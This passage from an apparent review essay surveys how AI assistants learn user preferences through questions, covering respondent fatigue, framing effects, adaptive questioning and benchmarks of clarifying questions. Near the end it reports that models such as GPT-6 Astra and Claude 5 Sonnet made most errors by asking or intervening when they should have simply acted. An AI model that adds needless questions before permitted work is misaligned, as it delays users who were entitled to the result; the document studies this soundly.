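A system can also misread free-text replies. In the email task, one of Li and colleagues' participants said that an address didn't need a full stop after the @ sign. GPT-4o took this to mean that the participant would reject "user@domain.edu", but they accepted it. A system can also count the same evidence more than once. If a travel assistant triples the odds that a user is a nervous flyer each time they mention disliking planes, three mentions multiply the odds by 27, although the user has given only one piece of information. Repeating its interpretation back to the user can reduce the risk of such errors, but that takes up another question.

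### People and simulated users

Of the systems here, only GATE and OPEN were tested with people answering the questions live. Language models simulated the users in the tests of BED-LLM's film recommendations, Google's trained questioner, the housing system and GUIDE. Simulated users make experiments cheap, but they are unusually easy to question. GUIDE's simulated investors, for example, each had a hidden set of fixed weights, which matches the assumption built into GUIDE about its users. BED-LLM's test was somewhat harder because it included cases where one model asked the questions and a different model answered them, and BED-LLM kept its advantage in those cases.

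Li and colleagues repeated their experiments with GPT-4 playing various characters to test how well simulated users can stand in for people. The methods that worked better with simulated users generally also worked better with people for articles and email addresses, but not for moral judgements. In the moral task, each character had a one-line description such as "You subscribe to a Kantian code of ethics", whereas few people judge the theft of a loaf of bread by a single theory. Results with simulated users are therefore reasonable evidence about questions on films or flats, but much weaker evidence about questions on moral values.

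## How many questions can people answer before the answers get worse?

A simulated user answers the thirtieth question as carefully as the first. Real people change as an interview goes on, and "fatigue" has become a loose name for several different changes:

| Change | What happens to the answers |
|---|---|
| Dropping out | They stop |
| Careless answering | They become less consistent |
| Learning the task | They become more consistent, so early answers look poor by comparison |
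| Adopting a shortcut | They stay consistent but reflect different priorities |

In the Bradley–Terry formula, careless answering lowers β and learning raises it, while the weights stay the same. Taking a shortcut when answering changes the weights. Suppose a traveller with weights of 0.4 for cost, 0.3 for time and 0.3 for emissions starts looking only at the price after ten questions. Every later answer favours the cheaper trip, so the assistant becomes increasingly certain that only cost matters. It then books the $100 coach, although the traveller would have chosen the $200 fast train after considering both properly.

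Whether people finish depends heavily on why they are answering. Nearly everyone who started the 12 questions about executive-education programmes finished them, while few participants in the kidney study completed all five long sessions. The tests of AI systems on real people give little evidence of when an ordinary user would give up, because the researchers set the length in advance.

### Carelessness sets in later than expected

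In 1994, Bradley and Daly found that answers to a travel survey became noisier over a series of up to 16 choices. Their result became a standard argument for short surveys, although it came from a single dataset. *Not bored yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012) looked for the same pattern in five other travel surveys with 8 to 16 questions. Each person received the questions in a random order, so the later ones were no harder on average.

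The researchers estimated the equivalent of β separately for the first question, the second, and so on. None of the surveys showed a steady decline, and several showed a rise. In one group of Atlanta drivers, β was 23% higher at the eighth question than at the first. Someone who picked the better option 80% of the time at the first question would pick it 85% of the time by the eighth. In a Danish survey, many people simply chose the left-hand option in the first question, but this became less common in later questions.

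Bradley and Daly's survey drew all its pairs from the same nine options until it could infer a complete ranking. Hess and colleagues suggest that seeing the same options repeatedly may have bored people. An adaptive system can easily repeat options too, for example by comparing the current favourite with one rival after another.

Other surveys they review gave mixed results. In some, answers became more consistent for the first six to ten questions and less consistent after that.

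People answering market research surveys also stay reliable, on average, for up to 20 questions. In *How Many Questions Should You Ask In Choice-Based Conjoint Studies?*, Johnson and Orme (1996) reanalysed 21 commercial surveys in which people made 8 to 20 choices each. They randomly split each survey's respondents into two groups and checked how closely the groups' average partworths (the estimated values of each product feature) agreed. In the larger surveys, the squared correlation between the groups averaged 0.72 for the first five questions and 0.74 for the next five. Across all the surveys they compared, including those with 20 questions, answers from the second half of the interview were on average slightly more reliable than those from the first.

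People also became much faster, taking about 35 seconds for the first choice and about 12 for the last. Their answers were no less reliable, so an assistant shouldn't assume from quick replies alone that the user has stopped paying attention.

Online respondents have coped with longer series. When about 4,900 people made 30 choices each between imaginary presidential candidates, a candidate's party shifted the choice by 26 percentage points in the first question, 24 in the second and 23 in the last. *Respondent Fatigue in Choice-Based Conjoint* (2024), a talk at a Sawtooth Software conference, reported three studies with 32 choices each, some with trap questions to catch inattention, and found that fatigue occurred but had limited practical consequences. This roughly fits Sawtooth's help page *Selecting the Number of Tasks*, which warns that data may be poor beyond about 30 questions.

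So carelessness is probably not the main problem in an interview of 10 or 20 short choices, at least when people have agreed to take a survey. A user who only wants to book a train ticket may lose interest much sooner.

### Reliable answers to a different question

Johnson and Orme also found that brand mattered less relative to price as people answered more questions, a change their reliability scores had not shown. Brand mattered 1.93 times as much as price in the first question, but about the same by the tenth. The shift was much smaller among people who had already completed another conjoint interview.

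Johnson and Orme think people start by using the brand as a stand-in for quality, then become "better shoppers" who notice finer differences. Early answers may still predict impulse purchases better, while later answers may suit carefully considered ones.

*The More You Ask, the Less You Get* (Li, Krefeld-Schwalb, Wall and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such shifts make predictions worse. It measured *external validity*, or how well preferences inferred from a person's answers predict what that person does elsewhere.

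Their first experiment examined how people reach their answers. In it, 300 online workers chose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later, such as $21 now or $27 in 11 days. Everyone answered 16 of these questions, then the same 16 again with the amounts changed by 1–2% to disguise the repetition. In each round, people saw the delays either in days or in hours. Each amount and delay was hidden in a box that opened when the mouse moved over it, so the researchers could track what people looked at.

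People opened 8.9 boxes on average for the first question and 4.9 for the last. They also increasingly compared the two amounts or the two delays, instead of weighing each payment against its own delay. In the first round, comparisons of amounts increased more when delays were shown in days, and comparisons of delays increased more when delays were shown in hours, so the shortcut depended on how the questions looked. People who shifted more towards comparing amounts also became more willing to wait for the larger payment (correlation 0.31).

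This experiment shows that people changed their method, but not that their answers became worse. Average patience did not change significantly as the questions went on. People also gave the same answer in both rounds about as often for later questions as for earlier ones.

### Where the predictions stopped improving

The next test compared answers with behaviour. It used two existing datasets of 1,308 and 478 people, all of whom had answered 20 adaptive questions about money and delay. The researchers estimated each person's *patience*, which is how well a payment keeps its value as the wait grows, and *present bias*, which is the extra attraction of getting something immediately.

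They recalculated both after every answer and used them to predict three outcomes: the person's answers to 12 other questions about money and delay, an index of self-reported habits such as smoking and paying off credit cards, and the person's credit score (for 417 people). The table shows the prediction error on the researchers' transformed scale, where lower is better.

| Preference and outcome | After 1 answer | At its lowest | After 20 answers |
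|---|---|---|---|
| Patience, other money questions | 0.720 | 0.702 (9 answers) | 0.728 |
| Present bias, other money questions | 0.774 | 0.722 (7 answers) | 0.753 |
| Patience, habits | 0.780 | 0.754 (9 answers) | 0.754 |
| Patience, credit score | 0.780 | 0.746 (11 answers) | 0.761 |

The clearest peak is in the second row, where seven answers about present bias reduced the error by 0.052 and the next 13 undid 60% of that improvement. When the researchers used patience to predict the other money questions, the error after 20 answers was no lower than after one. These changes are small, and the later increases in error were statistically significant only for the other money questions.

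It is safer to conclude that predictions of habits and credit scores levelled off after six or seven answers. Li and colleagues write that more questions reduced validity for all three outcomes, but their figures for patience and habits show no loss.

The adaptive questions also became harder during the interview, which could have caused some of the decline. The last test therefore used fixed questions from an earlier study that tracked the eye movements of 70 people. In each of 20 questions, they chose among four laptops with six features, and one person won a laptop they had chosen. They looked at 77% of the information in the first question and 61% in the last, and focused more and more on a few features.

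Each person also made one choice among six laptops, either before or after the series. The researchers checked how much probability the estimated partworths gave to the laptop the person picked. Random guessing would give it 17%.

| When people made the separate choice | Best prediction | Average with more answers |
|---|---|---|
| After the series | 69%, from 6 answers | About 16 points lower |
| Before the series | 56%, from 3 answers | About 10 points lower |

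These drops are large, but they come from a single choice by each of 70 people. Everyone also saw the same 20 questions in the same order, so the particular questions may have contributed. The eye-tracking is good evidence that people took shortcuts, but weaker evidence that the shortcuts caused most of the decline, because the change in where people looked accounted for only about one percentage point of the drop in the first row.

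### How precision can rise while validity falls

Li and colleagues explain the peak with a simple model. Each answer reduces random error in the estimate, but it also gives the person practice at the task and makes them more likely to take a shortcut. The estimate becomes more precise, but it converges on the priorities the person uses in the interview rather than those they use elsewhere.

Suppose that people's true preferences have a variance of 1 and fully determine what they do. The correlation between the estimate and their behaviour is then

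external validity = 1 / √(1 + variance from noise + variance from the shortcut)

For illustration, let the noise start at 2 and shrink by 39% with each answer. Let the shortcut's variance start at zero and cover about 5% of its remaining distance to 1 each time:

| Answers | Noise | Shortcut | External validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
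| 12 | under 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 20 | under 0.001 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

After 20 answers, the estimate has almost no random error left, yet it predicts behaviour slightly worse than the estimate after three.

In this model, better questions raise peak validity as well as saving time. If each answer removed 63% of the noise instead of 39%, validity would peak at 0.91 after four answers rather than at 0.86 after seven, because the system would have collected most of the information before the shortcut had much effect. But the system would also have to stop sooner to get this benefit.

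A peak isn't inevitable. If people adopt the shortcut almost immediately, further questions do little more harm and still reduce the noise. If the shortcut resembles how people decide in real life, it does little harm at any point. Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that later answers may even predict choices people make often better than earlier ones do. For example, a commuter who buys the same kind of ticket every week may well look only at the price, while someone planning a honeymoon probably won't.

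### Why long surveys can look fine

The reassuring studies mostly measured reliability, meaning how consistent people's answers were, and taking a shortcut can increase it. For example, a traveller who always picks the cheaper trip never contradicts themselves. High reliability therefore rules out widespread guessing, but people's priorities may still have changed. Johnson and Orme concentrated on reliability because few of their surveys had extra questions that could test predictions.

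Most of those studies also estimated the preferences of a whole group. If some people start to look only at price and others only at travel time, their shortcuts may partly cancel out in the average. That average can be good enough for a company setting a price, but an assistant that acts for individual users will misjudge both kinds of people.

People can usually give consistent answers to 20 or 30 short choices, but after the first six to ten, an assistant may learn little more about what they do elsewhere. The limit of six to ten is much less certain than the limit of 20 or 30, because it comes from two kinds of task and the largest drops come from the smallest study.

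Li and colleagues suggest delaying shortcuts by changing the format of the questions, adding unrelated ones or giving people breaks, but they didn't test these remedies. An assistant could easily try breaks by asking three questions before each of several bookings instead of a dozen before the first.

### When the best question is a hard one

Adaptive questions tend to get harder as the assistant narrows down the weights, because it offers trips that the user values more equally. This follows the principle of choice balance in conjoint design. Close choices take more thought and, as in the kidney study, lead to more errors.

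Hard choices don't seem to make people refuse to answer. Johnson and Orme had suspected that respondents picked "none of these" to avoid choosing between two equally attractive products. But in the seven surveys with a clear pattern, people picked "none" less often when the second-best product was more attractive, which suggests they were rejecting poor products rather than avoiding difficult decisions.

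One remedy, from research on robots that learn what people want by asking them to choose between options, is to select questions by expected information gain. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) points out that this measure favours easy questions without any extra penalty for hard ones, because it subtracts the uncertainty that comes from response error. In the paper's example, the robot is equally unsure how the person will answer two questions, one as hard as possible for the person and the other as easy as possible, and the formula selects the easy one.

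Later systems such as BED-LLM and GUIDE share this preference because they also choose questions by expected information gain.

If the system's error model is right, this preference for easy questions costs no information, because the formula has already weighed ease against everything else. A stricter rule that avoids close choices altogether can cost a lot. Suppose a traveller cares only about cost and time, and the assistant has narrowed the time weight to either 0.45 or 0.55, with equal probability. With β at 10, two possible questions compare like this:

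| Question | Chance of "yes" at 0.45 | Chance of "yes" at 0.55 | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you pay $200 more to save eight hours? | 27% | 73% | 0.16 bits |
| Would you pay $100 more to save eight hours? | 85% | 96% | 0.03 bits |

The second question is easier, but it provides only about a sixth as much information as the first because nearly everyone gives the same answer. The first would provide slightly more information even if the traveller gave up and answered it at random half the time.

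The assistant could also stop here and assume a time weight of 0.5. Its worst mistake would then leave the traveller about $45 worse off, and only if the two trips differed as much in price and time as those in the first question.

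## Do the wording and order of questions change the answers?

Wording, like shortcuts, can cause errors that more answers do not remove. Suppose a traveller gives cost and time equal weight and doesn't care about emissions. The assistant describes every slower trip as "losing" several hours, which makes the traveller weigh time 1.5 times as heavily. Their answers then fit a time weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5. If each answer is as informative as the $200 offer in the earlier example, the random error is about 0.05 after four answers, 0.02 after 25 and 0.01 after 100, but the error from the wording stays at 0.1. The assistant becomes certain that the traveller would pay $37.50 to save an hour, when the right figure is $25.

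A *framing effect* is a change in people's answers caused by describing the same options differently. It pushes answers in the same direction, unlike ordinary response error.

### The same options in different words

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 people, 72% chose the certain programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the certain programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22% chose it.

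The type of question can matter as much as its wording. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), 173 students chose between pairs of bets. One bet in each pair was likely to win a modest amount, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other offered a larger but less likely prize, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both of these bets are worth just under $4 on average. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

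The students chose the bet more likely to win in 51% of pairs but put the higher price on it in only 12%. Careless answers would pull both figures towards 50%, so carelessness can't explain the gap. Nearly three-quarters of the students priced the other bet higher every time they had chosen the likelier one, and they had rated those preferences as no weaker than their others.

The pattern also appeared when 14 students played for real money, gave each answer three times and heard their earlier answers before the last one. They chose the bet more likely to win in 57% of pairs but priced it higher than the other bet in 30%. Casino customers made the same reversals in a later experiment, reported in Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

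Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who name a price start from the prize and adjust downwards, while a choice has no such starting point. An assistant may therefore learn different weights for the same user depending on whether it asks "how much would you pay for the faster trip?" or "which trip would you take?"

### Is there a preference to find?

Such experiments led to the view, which Slovic describes in *The Construction of Preference*, that people often form a preference while they answer instead of reporting one they already had. If so, the assistant's estimate of the weights partly reflects its own questions, and no neutral wording would reveal the true weights.

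One reply is that many preferences are stable but bad questions measure them badly. The betting experiments partly support this. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked other students for the highest price they would *pay* for a bet, the reversals became much less common. Sellers had asked for $3.56 more than the large-prize bets were worth on average, while buyers offered 4 cents less. Much of the original effect therefore came from asking for a selling price, which led people to name a high one.

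Clear preferences also stay the same when questions are repeated. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, an earlier study of choices about which patient should get a kidney, reports that for pairs where nearly everyone favoured the same patient, individuals gave the same answer at least 99% of the time over two weeks.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, distinguish answers by how far they reflect a genuine preference. Some answers express no opinion, because people give them only to be cooperative. Others reflect whichever considerations came to mind, but still carry some information. A genuine preference should stay the same over time, survive rewording, predict behaviour and fit the person's related attitudes. In data that AI developers could use for training, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of what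 was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent raters may have held different values as well as weaker ones, so the change doesn't show that the remaining ratings were more accurate.

Most travellers have weighed money against time, but few have weighed time against kilograms of carbon. The wording of the assistant's questions probably affects answers more for the unfamiliar trade-off.

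### When every user gets a different questionnaire

In a fixed survey, researchers can give half the respondents a different wording and compare the groups. They can also shuffle the questions so that order effects roughly cancel out in the average. An adaptive system loses much of this protection. Its users answer different questions, so a difference between two users may come from their values or from what the system asked them. An assistant acting for one person also has no group to average over.

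A badly worded question can also keep the assistant from asking a useful second one. In the earlier choice between a $100 coach and a $200 train, the assistant first asked whether the user wanted a cheap trip. If they declined, it booked the train without asking anything else. It assumed that a cost-led user would decline by mistake 10% of the time. Suppose that calling the cheap trip "basic" makes 40% of cost-led users decline and affects nobody else. Then 31% of the users who decline are cost-led, not the 10% the assistant assumes. A second, better-worded question would be worth 0.063, more than the 0.05 penalty for asking it. But the assistant calculates that a second question is worth nothing, so it doesn't ask one and never discovers the mistake.

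The order of questions also matters in the standard gamble, where an interviewer varies the odds to find the utility of a health outcome. *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire* describes two common sequences. The interviewer either lowers the chance of success step by step or alternates between high and low chances, such as 100%, 10% and 90%. Lenert and colleagues found in 1998 that the sequence affects the utilities people appear to have.

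The order of questions could change the answers if people stick to their last answer when they are unsure. Suppose a patient would clearly take a treatment with more than a 90% chance of success, would clearly refuse one with less than 70%, and is unsure in between. If the chance starts high and falls, the patient keeps accepting until 70%, which gives their current health a utility of 0.7. If it starts low and rises, they keep refusing until 90%, which gives a utility of 0.9.

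*A pilot Internet "Value of Health" Panel* used rising odds because people had found it hard to complete the version in which the odds jump back and forth. That is a sensible reason, but making the questions easier to complete doesn't make the result more accurate.

This problem would probably affect Chajewska and colleagues' program for prenatal tests less at first, because a shift of 0.1 would rarely change the answer to its easy early questions. It would be more likely to change the answers to later questions, which came closer to the woman's point of indifference.

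### How an AI phrases its questions

A language model that writes its own questions can word them differently for each user. *SparkMe* (2026), which describes an AI interviewer, counts a question as leading if it introduces new content, presupposes something or evaluates the person's reply. "Since you care about the climate, would you take the train?" is leading because it presupposes that the user cares about the climate, and how much they care is what the travel assistant is trying to learn.

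There is little direct evidence of how an AI's phrasing changes people's answers. The closest experiment is Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues' *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). People compared short routes in a driving game where each move lost one point, each coin earned one and reaching the goal earned 50. A person could favour the route that had collected more points so far, or the one that showed better decisions about how to reach the goal. In some settings, changing only the question moved people's answers significantly closer to the standard that the learning program assumed, but in others it didn't.

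The researchers see this as a way to improve training data, since a program learns better when people answer in the way it expects. They knew the scoring rule in the game, so they could check that the program had learned the right one, but nobody knows a traveller's true weights. A question that makes the traveller's answers fit the weighted sum more closely could also make the weights the program learns less accurate.

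Wording also affects language models' answers, which matters when the models stand in for users. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models choices like the disease problem, on topics that included a fund and a wildfire. All six chose the certain option less often when the text described outcomes as losses rather than gains, with drops of 27 to 79 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest drop, from 84% with gains to 5% with losses.

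In the same study, 198 students showed a gap of 19 points when they had read little or no extra information. The students always saw the gain scenarios first, and the loss scenarios were about different topics, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models that found reasoning models were not sensitive to the wording. Still, a developer who chooses wording by testing it on simulated users should check that real users react the same way.

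### Do adaptive questions still save effort when preferences shift?

Keswani and colleagues tested this in their 2024 simulations of moral choices. They modelled people choosing between two options, which had 3 to 15 features each and were similar to the patients in the kidney studies. One adaptive method asked the question closest to a tie under its current estimate. The other, BALD, picked the question with the highest expected information gain. The simulations compared both with random questions for up to 50 answers, and all three methods fitted a weighted sum to the answers.

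In one set of tests, each simulated person changed their weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some people began to use only their most important feature, some went from one feature to all of them, and some switched to completely new weights. In other tests, the weights were stable but people didn't follow a weighted sum, or their answers were noisy. The table compares the adaptive methods with random questions:

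| Problem | Did adaptive questions predict new choices better? |
|---|---|
| Weights change, five features | Often with BALD, after 10–20 more questions |
| Weights change late, ten features | Often not, and sometimes they did worse |
| People use if-then rules | Slightly with BALD and many features, not with few |
| One feature's importance depends on another | Yes, if there are few such links |
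| People use features that the system lacks | By less and less as more features are missing |
| Random error in each answer | Yes with BALD; the near-tie method only if errors are small |
| Weights vary randomly from answer to answer | Hardly ever |

The last two rows show that the source of the noise matters. In the "random error" test, a person worked out both utilities from fixed weights and then made a mistake, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. BALD handled even large errors of this kind. In the last test, the person drew slightly different weights for every question. Narrowing down the weights probably achieves little if they change before the next question.

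Adaptive methods also recovered slowly from a late change because, unlike random questioning, they used outdated answers to choose new questions. For example, with ten features, neither adaptive method overtook random questions before the end when the change came after 20 or 30 questions and people simplified to their most important feature.

These simulations don't model the effects of wording. The simulated people changed at a fixed point regardless of what the system asked, so the adaptive questions could not have caused the change. Random questions are also a weak baseline for judging adaptive ones. Keswani and colleagues suggest that future tests include a fixed set of questions that worked well with earlier participants.

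### How unstable are real moral choices?

The kidney studies give some idea of which simulations are realistic. For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, people judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Repeated pairs differed only in the order of the patients and of their features. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, participants did not give their usual answer to controversial pairs 12–14% of the time.

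Haste doesn't seem to explain these changes. On one pair, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others. Answers were again least stable on close choices, which adaptive methods tend to select.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. Some of the disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session, because even models of a simulated person who followed fixed rules perfectly agreed on only 89%. The difference between 89% and 80% suggests that people's priorities also changed between sessions.

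In their later study of 404 people, Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on two measures, how often they changed their answers and how much their fitted models changed. The 147 people who were stable on both measures relied more and more on their most important feature, much like the simulated people who simplified. Another 153, who were unstable on both, kept using many features but shifted the importance of each, which looks more like the simulations where adaptive questions lost their advantage. Splitting at the median always creates a less stable half, so the size of this group doesn't show how common serious instability is.

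Instability made people much harder to predict. Models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For the unstable group, the errors also grew over time in three of four tests.

Choices alone don't show why someone has started choosing differently. A person who comes to rely on one feature may be tired, or may have worked out what matters to them. An assistant should adopt the change only in the second case.

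Asking people how they decide can help with a related problem, which is having the wrong model of their decisions. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) builds models from rules that people said they used in kidney choices, instead of assuming that people add up weighted features. These models predicted choices with high accuracy in data from 55 people. The price limit in the earlier conjoint example is a rule of this kind.

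### What people say and what they do

People can give the same answer however a question is worded and still not act on it. Keswani and colleagues point to research on the *value–action gap*, which suggests that people's general values are fairly stable but applied inconsistently. Suppose a user tells the travel assistant that the climate matters most, which fits an emissions weight of 0.6, but their past bookings fit a weight of 0.2. Given the flight and the slow train from the first example, the assistant would book the train if it relied on what the user said and the flight if it relied on their bookings.

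Past behaviour isn't necessarily a better guide than stated answers. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, note that choices also reflect habits, impulses and constraints. For example, the user's employer may have insisted on the flights. Stated answers can mislead too, because people may describe what they wish they valued. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who thought their answers would train an AI sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it norms they wanted it to have.

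The assistant should probably follow the stated weight if the user wants help to fly less, but doing so may lead to bookings the user resents if they just want a convenient trip. The assistant can't tell from the mismatch alone which kind of user it has, so it has to ask. The kidney studies can't show which weight to follow either, because their participants judged hypothetical patients and never had to act on their views.

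### Repeating and rewording

Repeating a question is the simplest check, but each repeat uses up one of the few questions the assistant can ask and reveals little about one person. If the assistant repeats two questions, a user who errs 10% of the time will answer both consistently 67% of the time, and a user who errs 25% of the time will still do so 39% of the time. Repetition also misses any bias that is the same on both occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and so appears perfectly reliable.

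Asking about one trade-off in two ways can expose such a bias. The assistant might ask "would you pay $100 more to arrive four hours sooner?" and later "would you arrive four hours later to save $100?" Both questions test whether an hour is worth $25 to the user. Someone who answers "no" to both may be nearly indifferent, or may favour whichever trip the question treats as the starting point. The assistant should then keep a range of possible values instead of trusting one answer.

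Averaging the two answers removes the bias only if the wordings shift the answers by equal amounts in opposite directions. Asking people to sell or buy bets did not shift their prices equally. If the right price for a large-prize bet is its average value, the midpoint between the sellers' and buyers' prices would still be about $1.76 too high.

More information about the options may also reduce the effect of wording. When Chandramouli and Gernand let six language models read up to four extra facts, the gap between gain and loss wording fell to 10 points or less in four of the models, but GPT-4o-mini's stayed above 60. Most of the extra facts counted against the gamble, so they may have pushed the models towards the certain option whatever the wording. Students who chose to read more showed no clear gap, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

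If people's preferences settle with practice, the system can give their early answers less weight, as Keswani and colleagues suggest. But if people start using a shortcut as the interview goes on, as the laptop study in the last section indicates, this would give less weight to the better answers.

### Random questions and a profile to correct

A few random questions could protect against some of these errors. Because they don't depend on earlier answers, they test whether those answers have misled the assistant. The test is weak for a single user, since a model that is right 80% of the time will still get two or more of five random questions wrong in 26% of cases. But a developer could use the same questions across many users to find out which wordings lead to bad predictions.

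Users can also correct the system directly. Wojtowicz and colleagues had people make 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. After each choice, some participants saw three guesses about their preferences, such as that they loved emotional films. One group could keep or delete each guess, and another could move it along a five-step scale. The table shows how much these corrections improved predictions of the same person's other choices, compared with learning from the choices alone:

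| Way of correcting | Moral dilemmas (450 people in the study) | Films (449 people in the study) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or delete | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Five-step scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Corrections helped most when the system had seen only a few choices, which suits an assistant that can ask only a few questions. But each choice came with three extra judgements, 60 in a full session, so some of the benefit may come simply from asking for more information.

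Participants preferred the corrected profile in all four conditions, including the one where it predicted their choices no better than the uncorrected one. A user's approval is therefore weak evidence that a profile is right. The five-step scale also started at the system's guess, which could influence the answer.

The experiment didn't test whether people can spot an error that came from the wording of a question. Such errors may be easier to spot if the profile contains amounts people can judge. The traveller in the opening example might accept "time matters more to you than cost" without much thought, but they could correct the number in "you would pay $37.50 to save an hour".

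## Do AI assistants ask good questions in ordinary conversation?

The question with the highest expected information gain can be an awkward one to put to someone who only wants a train ticket. Suppose the travel assistant wants to know how much a new user cares about emissions. It could ask either of these:

- "Would you pay $160 more to avoid 70 kg of carbon?"
- "Do you care about the environment?"

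The question about the environment fits easily into a conversation, but most people will say yes. With the earlier probabilities (50% cost-led, 30% time-led, 20% emissions-led), if every emissions-led user and 80% of the others say yes, the answer provides 0.06 bits on average. The $160 question provides 0.36 bits if users give the answer that fits their type 90% of the time. But few people know whether 70 kg of carbon is a lot. If users therefore answer at random half the time, the error rate rises from 10% to 30% and the $160 question provides only 0.08 bits, hardly more than the environment question.

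*Asking What Matters* (2026) describes the same trade-off for AI systems that write software. "Can you provide more details?" is easy to answer but gives the system little guidance. The system might need to know the internal state of a cache manager, but a typical user couldn't answer a question about it.

An assistant with a population prior can also ask off-topic questions. If liking night trains predicts many other preferences, the assistant may puzzle a user who wants a lunchtime flight by asking about night trains.

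Language models can phrase questions naturally. Deciding whether to ask is harder, and two large benchmarks have found opposite mistakes.

### Asking too little

*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) turned ten existing sets of test problems, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and social reasoning, into conversations with simulated users. Each user has hidden preferences about how the model should explain its answer, and these depend on the situation. The same person may want technical terms while studying for a medical exam and plain words during her own medical emergency.

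The researchers tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic under three conditions. The model either received only the problem, had up to five turns to find out the user's preferences, or received the full profile. Another language model rated how well each response satisfied each preference, and the researchers averaged these ratings, giving more weight to preferences that mattered more to the user. They converted the ratings to the scale used in the CAPE tests, from 0 for a generic response to 100 for one written with the full profile.

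Although the prompt told the models to ask questions, they asked only 1.42 on average. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task (29.0%), the score was negative, meaning the responses suited users less well than generic ones. Each score is an average over many users, so 29.0% is not the share of individual conversations that went wrong. The highest score was 40, so no model achieved half of the possible improvement on any task.

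Li and colleagues think the models over-corrected, changing parts of the response that already suited the user. Models that asked more questions generally did better (a correlation of 0.445), and the gains levelled off after three to five turns. But when the researchers made models ask exactly two, four or eight questions, asking more improved responses to social problems and worsened responses to mathematical and scientific ones.

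Personalising also led to more wrong answers. The models solved 65.2% of the problems when they knew nothing about the user, 61.8% with the full profile and 60.1% after asking questions. Two-thirds of the drop therefore came from tailoring the response, and would have occurred even if the models had asked perfect questions.

### Asking too much

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested whether models know when a question is unnecessary. Their rule for what to do needs no probabilities:

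- **Act** if at least one option is acceptable under every preference the user might have.
- **Ask** if each possible preference has an acceptable option, but no option is acceptable under all of them.
- **Relax** if no option meets the user's fixed limits. The model should then propose the smallest permitted change to those limits.

Suppose a traveller has set a maximum price but hasn't told the assistant whether time or emissions matter more. If one affordable train is both the fastest and the cleanest option, the assistant should book it. If a flight is faster but a train is cleaner, it should ask which matters more. If nothing is affordable, knowing this won't help, so the assistant should suggest a higher limit. Calculating the value of information would lead to fewer questions than this rule, because the assistant could also act without asking when a wrong guess is unlikely or would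 do little harm.

The benchmark has 4,320 tasks about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching two groups of people or things. The tasks come in similar pairs, and the model should act in one task of each pair and ask a question or relax a limit in the other. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.57% of the tasks. It made 303 of its 321 errors in tasks where it should have acted, getting 14% of those tasks wrong compared with less than 1% of the others. Claude 5 Sonnet also made most of its errors, 468 of 551, in tasks where it should have acted.

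More precise instructions changed these decisions. Li and colleagues gave three models the same 2,160 tasks with three sets of instructions:

| Instructions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude 5 Sonnet | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6% | 85.7% | 92.1% |
| Required output stated explicitly | 94.6% | 90.6% | 95.8% |
| The same, plus supporting evidence | 97.6% | 94.2% | 97.0% |

The explicit instructions listed the allowed decisions and what each had to include. For example, a proposal to change a limit had to include an option that the change would make possible. The last version also required evidence, such as the best option under each possible preference. If the same option is best under every preference, the model doesn't need to ask, and having to write this out may explain part of the improvement. Better formatting can't explain GPT-6 Astra's gains, because its output was readable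 under all three sets of instructions. Once the required output was explicit, a reminder that intervention might or might not be needed added little.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

In PrefDisco, a mathematics problem gives no sign that the user wants worked examples, and a model can write a plausible answer without asking. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, the prompt makes it clear that a preference is missing and allows the model to respond with a question. Both results would make sense if models tend to ask about preferences that are obviously missing, whether or not those preferences matter.

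The benchmarks also test for different mistakes. Every PrefDisco user has hidden preferences, so the right number of questions is never zero. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, half the tasks require no intervention, so a model that asks whenever something is missing will often be wrong. PrefDisco also tested older models, such as GPT-4o and o3, so its average of 1.42 questions may not apply to models released in 2026.

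### Training models to hold better conversations

Developers usually train a language model by rewarding single responses. A question gets little reward under this method, because its benefit comes later in the conversation. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a response for what happens after it:

1. The model writes several possible responses, some of which may be questions.
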